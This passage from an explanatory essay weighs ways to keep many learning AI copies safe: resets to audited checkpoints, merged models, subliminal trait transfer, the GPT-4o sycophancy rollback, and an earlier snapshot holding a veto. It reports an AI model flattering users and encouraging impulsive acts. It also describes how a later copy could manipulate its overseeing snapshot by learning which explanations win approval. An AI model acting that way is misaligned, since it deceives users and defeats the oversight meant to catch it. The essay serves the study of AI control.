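Approving notes one at a time may not keep r low, since harmless notes about finished chores made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe. A better check would load all the approved notes into a copy of the checkpoint and repeat the safety tests on it. The evaluator would then have to certify each job's set of notes along with the checkpoint, which requires some of the testing that resets were supposed to avoid.

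### What a reset cannot undo

Returning a copy to its checkpoint doesn't undo its actions in the outside world, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a way to trace a faulty memory through the plans and actions that depended on it and redo only the affected steps. But the method repairs only what the agent stores. Redoing a step that affects the outside world requires a tool that can reverse or compensate for the first attempt.

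Tracing also requires complete records. If the billing copy used a wrong price for three weeks, the hospital needs to know which bills used that price, and a missing link in the log could hide some of them. The fresh copy can't identify them, because it has no memory of sending those bills.

Resets work best alongside limits on irreversible actions, because a monthly reset gives little protection against a copy that can empty a bank account in a minute.

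### Merging lessons and releasing new snapshots

A developer could put what the copies have learned into the next checkpoint, evaluate that checkpoint once and start every copy from it. This would preserve much more learning than giving each fresh copy its own notes, provided that the lessons combine well.

Hanson's doubt about merging has some experimental support. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), researchers trained one variant of a small Gemma model to classify harmful prompts and another to refuse them, then combined their weights using four standard methods. Refusal survived all four, but the merged models largely lost the ability to classify, because refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much. This was one small model with two skills, so larger models may do better. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that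 a merged model may have weaknesses that come from combining harmless parts. Evaluators would therefore have to test a merged model as a new system, even if every copy that went into it was safe.

Training the next checkpoint on text that the copies wrote has a less obvious risk. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), one model can pick up another's trait from unrelated data, such as number sequences, if both started from the same base model. A developer's copies all share a base, so someone could check every document from the law firm's copy, find nothing wrong and still pass on a bad tendency by training on those documents. Using a different base may not prevent this, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences also spread between models with different starting weights and training data.

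The simplest policy is to choose one experienced copy and release it as the next checkpoint. At the 1% monthly rate, a copy that has worked for six months has a 5.8% chance of being bad. If a test catches 90% of bad copies, a copy that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being bad. The average risk is the same as if the developer tested and released a thousand separate copies, but because all the new copies come from one checkpoint, either all of them are bad or none are. In return, the developer can spend its whole testing budget on one system instead of dividing it among a thousand.

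Using one checkpoint for all thousand jobs would lose much of the specialised skill Hanson wants to keep. But he expects that workers doing a similar range of tasks might all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, which suggests a checkpoint for each kind of job. With 20 kinds of job and a team that completes one thorough audit a week, each kind would get a new checkpoint every 20 weeks. In between, copies could keep learning but return to their latest audited checkpoint every month.

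The main advantage of returning copies to an audited checkpoint is that lasting changes can happen no faster than evaluations. The drawback is technical. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor's five-hour cycle lets them train Composer on data from nearly the same version they are updating. Training on data from an older version is harder and makes the model more likely to take a rewarded habit too far. A commercial rival that tested less could also release improvements sooner. Small losses could still add up from one checkpoint to the next, as they can with medical devices.

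### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to reverse an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

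OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users began complaining right away. By Sunday, complaints and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in full use for roughly four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

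Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the quantitative results were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Returning to a checkpoint can therefore restore a flawed model, and the prospect of losing improvements can discourage a developer from going back far enough. OpenAI replaced the model with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August.

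OpenAI also had an easier task than the developer of a thousand learning copies would. It was restoring one version used by hundreds of millions of people, so a fault quickly produced many complaints. If only the law firm's copy had become sycophantic, perhaps thirty people would have been able to notice, and some of them would have liked the flattery. The developer would then have to decide whether to reset only that copy or all thousand, and which notes to keep. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and restoring earlier weights would not by itself remove such memories.

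### An earlier snapshot with a veto

Byrnes's variant keeps the changed copy in use but gives an earlier snapshot of it a veto over some of its actions. For example, the law firm's copy could keep six months of legal learning but need approval from the January version before sending a client's files outside the firm. This preserves far more learning than a reset and could stop an irreversible action before it happens.

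Byrnes has two objections. One is that the later copy might trick or manipulate the January snapshot. The snapshot doesn't know what has happened since January, so it has to rely on someone's account of the case, and the later copy is the obvious source. The later copy may also get better at persuasion with practice. Over 500 requests for approval, it can learn which explanations work, while the snapshot starts afresh each time and can't learn from being fooled. The developer could make this harder by giving the snapshot the original documents and hiding its reasons for each refusal from the later copy, which would still find out which requests had failed.

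His other objection is that the later copy may have improved, in which case the snapshot would hold it back. Suppose the copy has learned that a court now requires firms to disclose a certain kind of document. The January snapshot might veto the disclosure because the rule was different then. Such mistakes would become more common as the snapshot aged. Replacing it each month with a more recent version would reduce them, but if the copy was slowly getting worse, the snapshot would get worse too, one month behind.

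The developer could keep the original snapshot and have a person decide whenever its judgment differed from the working copy's. If the copy made 20 important requests a day and the snapshot rejected 5% of them, someone at the law firm would have one case a day to review. A thousand copies would produce a thousand cases a day.
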